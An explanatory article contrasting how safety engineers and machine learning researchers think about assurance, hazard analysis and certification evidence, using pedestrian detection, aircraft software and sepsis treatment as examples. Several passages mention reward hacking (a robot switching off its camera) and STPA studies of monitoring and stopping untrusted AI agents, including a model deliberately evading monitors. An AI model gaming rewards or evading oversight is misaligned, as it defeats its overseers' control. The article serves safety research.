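# How safety-critical engineers and machine learning researchers disagree about assurance

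## Who are the two communities, and what does each mean by assurance?

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety, together with the work that produces that confidence. It has long concerned the people who build safety-critical systems, such as flight controls, nuclear reactors and railway signals, whose failure can kill or injure people or badly damage property or the environment. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning researchers decide whether a program works mostly by measuring its performance on collections of data. The two communities had little to do with each other until manufacturers began to put learned components into cars, aircraft and medical equipment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*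 (2025), a report from the US National Academies, concluded that they have to reconcile their methods, standards and cultures.

### One detector, two first questions

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. A neural network draws a rectangle around each pedestrian in the picture from a camera behind the car's windscreen, and the car brakes when a rectangle lies in its path. They published the software along with a complete argument for the safety of its learned component.

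A certification engineer starts by asking which roads the car will drive on, at what speed and in what light. The engineer then asks who gets hurt if the network misses a pedestrian, or if it reports a pedestrian who is not there and the car brakes hard with a lorry close behind. The network's error rate matters too, but only after these answers have determined how low it needs to be.

A machine learning researcher usually starts from the error rate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to measure it. Researchers test detectors on a benchmark, a shared data set with an agreed scoring rule that lets different groups compare results. The benchmark here is CityPersons, a collection of street photographs with every pedestrian already marked. A detector gives each rectangle it draws a number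 between 0 and 1, and its users ignore rectangles below some cut-off. A low cut-off misses few pedestrians but raises many false alarms. The usual score, the log-average miss rate, is the geometric mean of the share of pedestrians missed at each of nine cut-offs, chosen to allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per picture. Ten published detectors score between 8.7 and 11.0 percent.

Those scores leave out pedestrians who appear less than 50 pixels tall or less than 65 percent visible. Feifel and colleagues show a street scene in which this rule excludes a person standing directly in front of the car. To fix this, they start from the stopping distance, as a certification engineer would. They calculate that an emergency stop at 30 km/h takes 22 metres, including margins, and that a pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the image. They give clearly visible pedestrians at least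 that tall a separate miss rate.

Accuracy and safety can diverge in other ways. *EPSM* (2025), a study of perception for automated driving, scored the same lane detections by both standards. The average accuracy measures were between 0.82 and 0.90, while the average safety score was 0.542 on a scale from 0 to about 1. The safety score is a constructed index, not a probability of harm, so the figure itself means little. The results for individual scenes are more useful. Some scenes with good accuracy scores failed the safety evaluation because a few of the missed objects were highly critical.

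### The traditional process in eight steps

The engineer's questions are part of a procedure with a fixed order. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reduces it to eight steps, using an aircraft autopilot as the example. Bloomfield and Rushby both come from critical systems engineering and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For an autopilot this includes the airframe and its aerodynamics, the weather, the crew, and the sensors with their failure modes and frequencies.
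2. System requirements. They state what effects the autopilot is to have on that world. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it keeps the aircraft within a set range of heights. How it does so stays open.
3. Hazard analysis. They search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. One such hazard is an uncommanded pitch down, in which the nose drops without any order from the pilot.
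4. Safety requirements. They set constraints on the system and limits on how often it may fail. For the gravest failures, the limit is that none should occur in the whole service life of every aircraft of that type. They also require defence in depth, so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.
5. Requirements validation. They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Remedies can bring hazards of their own: a fire suppression system in the electronics bay may itself fail. The analysis therefore goes round again until it settles.
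6. System specification. They describe how the autopilot will work. Anyone who finds a new hazard at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.
7. Implementation and verification. They build the autopilot and check that it satisfies the safety requirements. The checkers need some independence from the builders, and how much depends on the stakes.
8. Assurance case. They assemble the argument that all of this work is sufficient, and the authorities use it in deciding whether the aircraft may enter service.

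In verification and validation (V&V), verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is right. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of verification, even though the methods are mostly code review, testing and static analysis (examining a program without running it). They trace the failures that did occur to step 5 and the steps that feed into it, and give the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. A flight-control function called MCAS could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in that sensor. An engineer who knows this history will put little trust in a good test result if nobody has examined the requirements behind the test.

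A hazard is a potential source of harm in the system's interaction with its surroundings. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, which varies by setting. Engineers apply more rigour when the risk is higher, and an integrity level is the grade of rigour a system needs. Industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL) from E to A. Traffic lights might need only SIL 1, while SIL 4 systems, whose failure could be catastrophic, need more redundancy, more testing and tighter design limits.

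An assurance case (step 8) for safety is called a safety case. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims until a test report or an analysis can support each one. Some safety engineers criticize the format, and it takes a lot of work. SMIRK works only in a minimal set of driving conditions, yet Borg and colleagues needed 34 items of evidence for its network's safety case.

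### The machine learning lifecycle

Machine learning developers follow a shorter cycle, which McDermid and Jia divide into data management, model learning and model verification. In supervised learning, a very common form, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as "pedestrian". Training then adjusts the network's numerical parameters, of which there may be millions or billions, to reduce a loss function, a measure of the network's errors on the training examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and a network that makes no errors on its training examples may still make errors on new ones.

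Feifel and colleagues, for example, trained their detectors starting from networks that had already learned to classify everyday objects. They ran up to 50,000 rounds of adjustment, each using eight street pictures, and altered the pictures' brightness, contrast and colour to add variety. They kept the best-scoring version from each run.

Developers then evaluate the network on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. They differ in how strictly they hold these examples out. Feifel and colleagues picked their best versions by the score on CityPersons' validation pictures, and the field customarily reports its results on the same pictures. Scores tend to be somewhat too high when the same pictures were also used to choose the best version. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for learned components. It calls for development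 data for training, internal test data for checks during development, and separate verification data that has had no influence on training.

No stage of this cycle requires a written description of the operating environment. Safety engineers write down a system's operational domain, the conditions it is designed to work in, before anyone builds it. The National Academies observe that in machine learning, only the training and test data define those conditions, and only implicitly. The omission matters because the data a model receives in use can differ from the data it was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift.

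*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) measures the effect in a standard object detector, using a filter that rejects pictures on which the detector is likely to fail. The filter's threshold was set on ordinary photographs and then kept fixed. Among the pictures that passed, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in ordinary photographs, 71.4 percent in pictures affected by weather, and 34.2 percent on average across six unusual kinds of image. The weather figure is more relevant to driving than the average, which includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos that a car's camera seldom has to interpret. In the weather-affected pictures, the detector missed more than a quarter of the people even after filtering.

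Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 6 and 7 of the eight-step process difficult for any trained network, because nobody knows in detail how it produces a given output. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, also cause a problem with steps 1 to 5, because their developers do not know where customers will use them and so cannot describe the environment or analyse its hazards.

### The groups within each community

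Neither community is uniform. On the engineering side, functional safety specialists assess whether control systems and software carry out their safety functions correctly. They use integrity levels and standards such as IEC 61508 for industry and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A detector that works as built but misses a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

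System safety theorists look for the causes of accidents in the interactions between components, people and organisations. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning products, borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, the best-known of these theorists. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A thinner tank with a relief valve may protect people better. The chapter concludes that accuracy and robustness measure a model's reliability and do not by themselves support a claim of safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the same thinking to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of advanced AI. It supports the survey's mention of system safety but criticises the idea's absence from the summary and recommendations.

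Reliability statisticians ask what failure rate the evidence supports. They often caution against assuming that a backup system fails independently of the main one. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, both will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and programs from separate teams may fail on the same difficult inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, cite work by Bev Littlewood and D. R. Miller on this point. They accept that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but see no easy way to estimate by how much.

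Safety engineers also disagree with one another about learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can provide strong assurance for a large network itself, so engineers should surround it with simpler components that they can assure. The York method used in SMIRK's safety case is based on the more optimistic view that careful requirements, data and testing can support a claim about the network.

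On the machine learning side, applied perception researchers build detectors and compare them on benchmarks. Some work for carmakers, as Feifel does at Opel, and these researchers are often the closest to the engineers' concerns. Verification researchers try to prove mathematically that a network has some property, often robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the output.

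Frontier AI safety researchers study the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) lists among the field's topics testing for dangerous capabilities, interpreting a model's internal workings, and finding ways for people to supervise models that know more than they do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics and found that the safety papers mainly examine the technical capabilities of models and algorithms. A frontier model may end up in thousands of products, so it is harder to say what the system is than it is for a perception researcher's detector, which has one job in one kind of vehicle.

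Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, sum up the divide with two borrowed phrases, "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They want safe use of AI and think that much AI research pursues safe AI instead. This is a fair description of each community's tendencies, though Feifel's braking distances and the York method show that some people on each side also take the other's approach.

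### Words with two meanings

The same words circulate in both communities with different senses.

| Word | In safety-critical engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Acceptably low risk of harm from a system in its setting | Varies by group: preventing harmful outputs, alignment with human values, or avoiding catastrophe |
| Model | A description of the world or of a design, useful for prediction | The trained network |
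| Risk | Likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | Expected loss, in learning theory; often a type of catastrophe, in frontier AI safety |
| Confidence | Degree of belief in a claim about a system | A number that the network attaches to one output |
| Validation | Checking that the specification is the right one | Measuring performance on data outside the training set, often to choose between versions |

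The word "safety" causes the most confusion between the two communities. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to equating it with alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values. To an engineer, alignment is a system requirement, since it states what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system does it. For example, one of Khlaaf's requirements for a self-driving car is that it takes the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. An alignment researcher could answer that forcing others to swerve is itself against human values. Khlaaf argues that a well-meant specification does not replace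 a separate search for hazards, because systems that meet such specifications also cause harm.

AI researchers also differ in what they mean by "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that "AI safety" is used to mean preventing any harm from AI, preventing catastrophes from future systems, or a branch of safety engineering. They recommend the broadest sense. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. The paper proposes keeping "safety" for unintentional failures and "security" for deliberate attacks, which is closer to engineering practice.

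The two communities use the word "model" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby describe large language models as "model-free", meaning that these systems have no explicit description of the world from which to predict the effects of their actions. A machine learning researcher who takes "model" to mean the network will find the claim absurd.

"Confidence" is easier to confuse, because both sences are expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, a detection with a confidence of 0.6 is kept at a cut-off of 0.5 and discarded at 0.75. That number applies to one rectangle in one picture. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that an assurance case has to judge both how safe the whole system is and how confident the assessors can be in that assessment. For example, assessors might be 95 percent confident that the probability of failure is below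 one in a billion per hour. The two judgments are separate, so assessors can be very sure that a system is mediocre or have only weak grounds for thinking it excellent.

Machine learning has no settled counterpart to the term "assurance". In Bloomfield and Rushby's experience, engineers in the field speak instead of making systems "trustworthy" and of "aligning" them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers both communities a definition of assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. This definition covers both performance and safety, and Khlaaf warns against treating good performance as a substitute for safety.

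### The test for a substantive disagreement

A disagreement between the communities is substantive if it remains after both sides agree on their terms and on which system they are discussing, and if it would change a decision to accept or reject that system. The dispute over whether a language model has a model is not substantive, because it ends once both sides say what they mean by "model".

McDermid and Jia point out that safety standards often set targets such as one unsafe failure in 10 million operating hours, while machine learning developers are often content with error rates of a few percent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an algorithm with a 5 percent error rate would get 1,800 of them wrong every hour. The two figures measure different things, because the target applies to unsafe failures of a whole system and the error rate to mistakes by one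 algorithm. A car can still avoid a pedestrian the algorithm misses in one picture if the algorithm detects the person in the next picture, or if radar has already done so. McDermid and Jia therefore expect that redundant and diverse components can allow systems to meet the safety target despite such error rates in at least some cases.

That settles part of the disagreement, but it leaves open whether anyone can show that the added components reduce a particular car's unsafe failures to one in 10 million hours. McDermid and Jia say that this needs more work. Two assessors who agree on every definition can still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to approve the same car.

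## Where does safety analysis start: with the system or with the model?

The National Academies list hazard analysis as the first step of a functional safety assessment, before estimating risks or designing safeguards. Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could lead to harm in the setting where it is used. Machine learning researchers usually start instead from the mistakes a model makes or, at the frontier laboratories, from the dangerous things it may be able to do. Two careful teams can therefore identify different dangers in the same product.

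### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. They divide a system into components, or a process into steps, and write down what each one has to do. For each function, they list the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes, with their causes and effects. They then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

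In a car that brakes for pedestrians, one failure mode might be a dirty camera lens. Scores of 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 3 for detection would give it a risk priority number of 108. A drawback of multiplying the scores is that a moderate failure can rank above one of the worst possible severity. A failure with a severity of 10 gets only 40 if it is rare (2) and easy to detect (2), while a moderate failure with three scores of 4 gets 64.

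In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say traditional methods of this kind have worked particularly well where accidents start with a broken or malfunctioning part. They doubt these methods are enough for AI, because the methods suit systems that behave predictably and do not learn.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

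In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson argued that many accidents in software-heavy systems happen while every component works as designed, because the components interact badly and nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. She and John Thomas built a hazard analysis method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), on this idea.

The analysts begin with the losses that people want to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the surroundings are bad enough. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to what, and what information comes back. Controllers can be people, teams or programs. For each order, or control action, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The order to brake for a pedestrian gives these examples:

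| How the order can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path |
| It causes a hazard itself | The car brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind |
| It comes at the wrong time | The car brakes when it is already too close to stop |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front |

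Lastly, the analysts work out how each unsafe control action could happen. Every controller relies on a representation of what it controls, which can be wrong or out of date. For example, the car might brake too late because its software waits until the detector has found the pedestrian in several consecutive camera frames, a sensible precaution against false alarms. The camera, detector and brakes may all meet their specifications, so an engineer who examined each one separately would find no fault.

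Safety engineers differ over how much STPA adds. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose it for a study of AI agents over FMEA, fault trees and other methods that trace accidents to failed parts. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) recommends that AI companies try it but accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so an engineer who has to show that a system has fewer than one unsafe failure in 10 million hours needs other evidence.

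### Starting from the model

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the field's most influential papers. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. McDermid and Jia summarise its five problems:

- **Negative side effects.** The program does damage on the way to its goal.
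- **Reward hacking.** It earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt could switch off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People need a workable way to monitor the program and confirm its decisions.
- **Safe exploration.** The program has to try new actions in order to learn, and some of them may be harmful.
- **Distribution shift.** A diagnostic system developed on Asian patients, for example, may go into use in Europe.

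The paper uses a cleaning robot as its example, but its list would be much the same for a trading program or a drone. The list is therefore useful to researchers who want methods that work everywhere, but it does not help anyone decide which side effects matter in a particular hospital or factory. The two approaches do overlap, since McDermid and Jia equate avoiding negative side effects with avoiding hazards.

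Frontier laboratories have since added another starting point. They write threat models, which describe how an advanced model could contribute to a very severe harm, and set capability thresholds. They commit to taking predefined protective measures if a model reaches a threshold. In 2025, Mylius examined the laboratories' published safety frameworks and found that they mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways of identifying hazards, but that none describes a systematic method.

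Bloomfield and Rushby consider it plausible to start from the worst case when nobody knows how people will use a model, but they complain that developers and governments have not explained how they chose their worst cases. Studies that start from healthcare, law or education identify quite different hazards. In defence of the laboratories, Mylius accepts that once threat modelling has identified a potentially enormous harm, preventing it should come before attempting full coverage.

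### The sepsis case

McDermid and Jia worked through an example in which hazard analysis changed a learned system for recommending sepsis treatment. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are still uncertain. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to look for a better policy, meaning a rule that recommends a treatment for each patient state. McDermid and Jia's group rebuilt that system and compared its recommendations with the treatments recorded in MIMIC-III, a critical care database.

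At each step the program receives the patient's demographic details, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors given. It then picks one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The lowest vasopressor level is no drug, and the highest has a median dose of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

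Going from one end of that range to the other in a single step is dangerous. A rapid increase can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure collapse. The group therefore defined the hazard as a sudden change in vasopressor dosage, and set the limit at 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between steps. Under the learned policy, 35 percent of patients had such a change, compared with 2.6 percent under the clinicians' actual treatment.

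They then looked for causes. The group might have missed or misunderstood a safety constraint, developed the model without enough care, or made a programming error. From this analysis they wrote derived safety requirements, meaning those that a hazard analysis places on the parts of a system. The main one was to bring the rate of changes above 0.75 closer to the clinicians' rate. Three supporting requirements covered hazard identification, model development and code quality.

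The jumps occurred because the program based each recommendation on the patient's current state, which did not include the change from the previous dose. Machine learning researchers call this a mis-specified feature space. The group added the change in dose to the state and added a penalty to the loss function for changes above 0.75. After retraining, 7.87 percent of patients had a sudden major change, a reduction of 77.5 percent.

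McDermid and Jia consider the new policy much safer, and they are right about this hazard. But it still recommends sudden dose changes for three times as many patients as the clinicians did. The requirement is only that the rate be "closer to" theirs, so an assessor has no threshold for passing or failing the result. The comparison also relies on past records, which cannot show how patients would have fared under the program's advice. The group analysed only this hazard, which they took from clinical knowledge rather than a full search, and a policy that avoids sudden changes may still settle on the wrong dose.

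The work needed clinical knowledge to identify the jump in dosage as the concern, and knowledge of reinforcement learning to explain why the program made that jump and how to train it differently.

### The three-layer model

McDermid and Jia generalise from this case to what they call an "AI sandwich", with machine learning between two layers of established engineering practice.

In the top layer, safety engineers and specialists in the application analyse hazards, derive safety requirements and assemble the safety case. In the middle layer, machine learning developers collect data, train a model and check it against its performance goals and the derived requirements. In the bottom layer, software engineers treat the program like any other critical code. They follow rules that exclude error-prone constructions, and they use static analysis to find mistakes. For the sepsis software, the evidence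 from this layer was a report that listed no remaining programming errors.

Requirements go down through the layers and evidence comes back up. The process repeats when the evidence is bad, as with the first policy's 35 percent result.

McDermid and Jia's model leaves some problems open. They see no obvious way to rank machine learning techniques by how much they reduce risk, so they do not know whether integrity levels can work in the middle layer. The sepsis requirement was also unusually easy to build into training. With other kinds of learning, developers may have to put a separate monitor around the learned model instead. And a goal such as "perform better than a human" is hard to translate into requirements for one component.

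### Can a model without a setting be safe?

Many safety engineers hold that something can be safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that hazards lie in the environment, so a mechanism's safety can't be discussed in isolation. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Software still needs good general quality, just as a metal part needs good metal, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider much of the current work on AI assurance to be about this general quality.

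The Boeing 737 MAX shows why engineers insist on starting with the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for the airliner. The airliner's version had key differences, and Boeing did not tell pilots about them. Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that benchmark scores, alignment and robustness are properties of a component. Responsible designers need them, but they do not establish safety on their own. Roel Dobbe goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calling "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron.

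The developer of a general-purpose model has no single setting to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, and add that the developer does not know which other components will surround the model and might limit the damage it does. They conclude that the companies building applications must do the hazard analysis, and that model developers should work out which general claims about a model would help those companies most.

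Tests of the model alone are still useful. If a model cannot perform some dangerous task even with expert help and good tools, every company that builds on it benefits from knowing that, whereas a hazard analysis of one company's product is much less informative about another's. But a test for one dangerous ability gives no information about harms that require no unusual ability, such as when a model suggests a wrong dose and a tired doctor accepts it.

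Engineers can't always describe the setting of an ordinary safety-critical system completely either. The National Academies point out that cars and medical systems work in "open worlds", where they will encounter new kinds of vehicles or diseases even within their operational domain. Engineers then have to collect new data, retrain the model and change how the system responds. This problem is far greater for a general-purpose model.

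Safety analysis of a model becomes more manageable once someone chooses a use for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that frontier AI fits the usual definition of a safety-critical system in some deployment contexts. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had to choose a use when they analysed platforms that generate images from text. "Use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell which hazards anyone could control. They instead analysed how a user makes and publishes a video storyboard, because in that process the user chooses the prompts, filters screen the images, and a person decides whether to publish. As a result, their analysis covers only storyboards.

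### Trials on machine learning products

People who work on AI risks in industry have mixed feelings about these methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 of them at six companies and showed them FMEA and STPA. The participants strongly agreed that the methods would bring useful structure to their work, but expected the methods to fit badly with the industry's fast pace and its rewards for launching products. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Several wondered how to use either method on a model that has no defined application, or many. These were first impressions, because almost all the interviews lasted an hour or less.

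Some of the same researchers tried the methods themselves in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and use by artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

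For data preparation, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For the combined product, the numbers were 14 and 16. These totals don't show which method is better, because the researchers did not try to make the lists complete. With both methods, they found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including words that particular social groups use. They found problems between teams only with STPA, such as the people responsible for ethical requirements delivering them too late for the engineers to build the necessary filters.

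The first author led all the analyses, so findings from one method could have influenced the analysis with the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

*From Silos to Systems* covers a wider range of products. Besides the image platforms, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a program that warns of sepsis in premature infants and to one that doses insulin for people with diabetes. The basic steps carried over, but two features of AI required changes to the method. First, a program's role can shift without any change to its code. If a hospital starts requiring doctors to follow the sepsis warning, for example, the program effectively controls part of the treatment instead of just advising them. Second, a program's abilities can change through retraining or wider use, faster than the safeguards around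 it. Analysts applying STPA to conventional equipment can usually assume that its capabilities stay fixed.

The losses in this study range from an infant's death to an artist's loss of creativity. Many functional safety engineers would not call lost creativity a safety matter, though the procedure does not exclude it from analysis.

### Trials on frontier systems

A laboratory that uses its own model to write code or run experiments knows the setting well, so the objection about missing context is weaker there. The main trials of STPA on frontier AI have focused on this kind of internal use.

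Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside a company and may not be trustworthy. The scenario already included safeguards, among them automated monitors and human auditors. Mylius found possible causes of failure in the technology, the people and the organisation. For example, staff might notice an incident but delay a shutdown because of pressure to finish important work, or security staff might lack the authority to insist on one. Testing the model would not reveal either weakness.

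The comparison is a little unfair because the original sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also started with 18 hazards identified through threat modelling, focused on one, and traced only four unsafe control actions to their causes. The trial therefore shows how STPA can extend a threat model, but not whether STPA would have found the threats on its own.

Companies are most likely to object to the cost. Mylius responds with a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to analyse the reliability of an online service. Google judged that their findings would probably have allowed it to prevent at least four major incidents. This is better evidence of practical value than any of the AI trials offer, although it concerns conventional software and relies on hindsight.

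Mylius also suggests that language models could take over part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. It identifies hazards including unlogged model calls and a report being emailed while the tool's own checks still show errors.

Carlucci and colleagues carried out the broadest trial. They used public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier laboratory might deploy a coding agent, and assumed that the laboratory had monitoring, human code review and restricted access. They then applied STPA and two related methods.

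The first of these, systems-theoretic early concept analysis, checks whether a planned control structure is complete. Carlucci and colleagues used it to find about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published plans. In one case they found someone listed with authority to expand a deployment but nobody listed with authority to cut it back. They acknowledge that a company may have such a person, but outsiders cannot verify it. They used STPA to examine how an order to stop the agent could arrive too late because the company decides slowly or the warning sits in a queue.

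The other method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), examines how small variations in everyday work add up to a hazard. For example, exceptions to access rules may accumulate while the amount of code grows and the number of reviewers does not. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation along with its code and check whether the two agree instead of judging the code independently. Each control would still exist on paper and might pass an inspection on any given day.

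Carlucci and colleagues did not rank these candidate hazards because they had no operational data to estimate likelihood or severity. They expect that other analysts would draw the control structure differently. Their FRAM analysis assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which is not true of a model that deliberately evades its monitors. STPA can include such a model, as Mylius's untrusted agent shows, but Barrett and colleagues regard the use of STPA on systems with human-level general ability or beyond as an open question, with no evidence yet to support it.

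## What counts as evidence that a system is safe?

Hazard analysis produces a list of safety requirements, and engineers then have to show that the system meets them. Process evidence covers how people built the system, including who reviewed the design and which parts of the program the tests reached. Performance evidence covers what the system does when it runs, including its error rate on test pictures and its accident record. Certifiers of aircraft software rely largely on process evidence, while machine learning researchers rely almost entirely on performance evidence.

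Some reasoning has to connect the evidence to the safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what engineers have measured from the useful claim those engineers want to make. For example, engineers can measure that a set of tests found no errors, but to claim that the program contains no unreachable code, they also need a theory of why such tests would have exposed it. A researcher who uses a benchmark score to support a claim about a car on a wet road also needs a theory connecting the two.

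### Traceability and coverage in aircraft software

Developers of airliner software follow the DO-178C standard. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes it as essentially a series of supplements to DO-178B, the 1992 edition. DO-178B has 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A), 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The objectives require plans, reviews, tests and records, but developers choose how to meet them.

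Several objectives concern traceability, the link between requirements and code. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers must trace this link in both directions, showing which code implements each requirement and which requirement justifies each line of code. This reveals requirements that have not been implemented, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

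Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that their tests exercise. At Level C the tests have to execute every statement. Level A demands modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): for every decision in the program, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a car brakes if its braking system is on and either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

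| Test | System on | Camera reports obstacle | Radar reports obstacle | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the switch, tests 1 and 3 only in the camera, and tests 3 and 4 only in the radar. The outcome changes within each pair.

Developers have to derive these tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code. Rushby points out that MC/DC therefore does more than ensure thorough testing. It leads developers to write very detailed requirements, because the tests will not reach all of the code unless the requirements have almost the same branches. It also reveals code that the tests miss, which may be unreachable or may do something the requirements did not anticipate. A replacement for MC/DC that only tested the code thoroughly would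 lose both benefits.

### Why learned weights do not fit

A pedestrian detector consists of a fairly short program and a very large number of weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Engineers can trace and test the program like any other, but it mostly multiplies and adds, and whether the detector finds a pedestrian depends on the weights.

Suppose one requirement is that the detector must find people carrying umbrellas. Many weights contribute to this ability, and most of them contribute to others too. Vidot and colleagues conclude that developers cannot trace a trained network back to its requirements, and so cannot use traceability to show that the implementation is complete. Interpretability researchers can sometimes work out what a part of a network responds to, but traceability under DO-178C requires justifying every part.

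Coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve. A single photograph sends numbers through nearly every line of the program, so the tests can reach full statement coverage without including a pedestrian at night. Some researchers have instead measured the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that raising this share led to test suites that detected fewer defects.

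The mismatch matters less for software whose failure would have minor effects. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) presents a development process by which a learned component can meet the Level D objectives, which don't require structural coverage or tracing to individual lines of source code. Outside aviation, Ladkin (2025) reports that colleagues revising IEC 61508 see no way for a deep network to meet the standard's software requirements (*AI Hallucination Cases*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers).

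Engineers have started to look for substitute forms of evidence. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes guidelines that the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean drew up for a runway detector. Under these guidelines, developers trace the data to its origins, show that training is repeatable, and verify the finished model separately. An aviation standards committee has since developed its own approach to the traceability problem.

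### Training data as the specification

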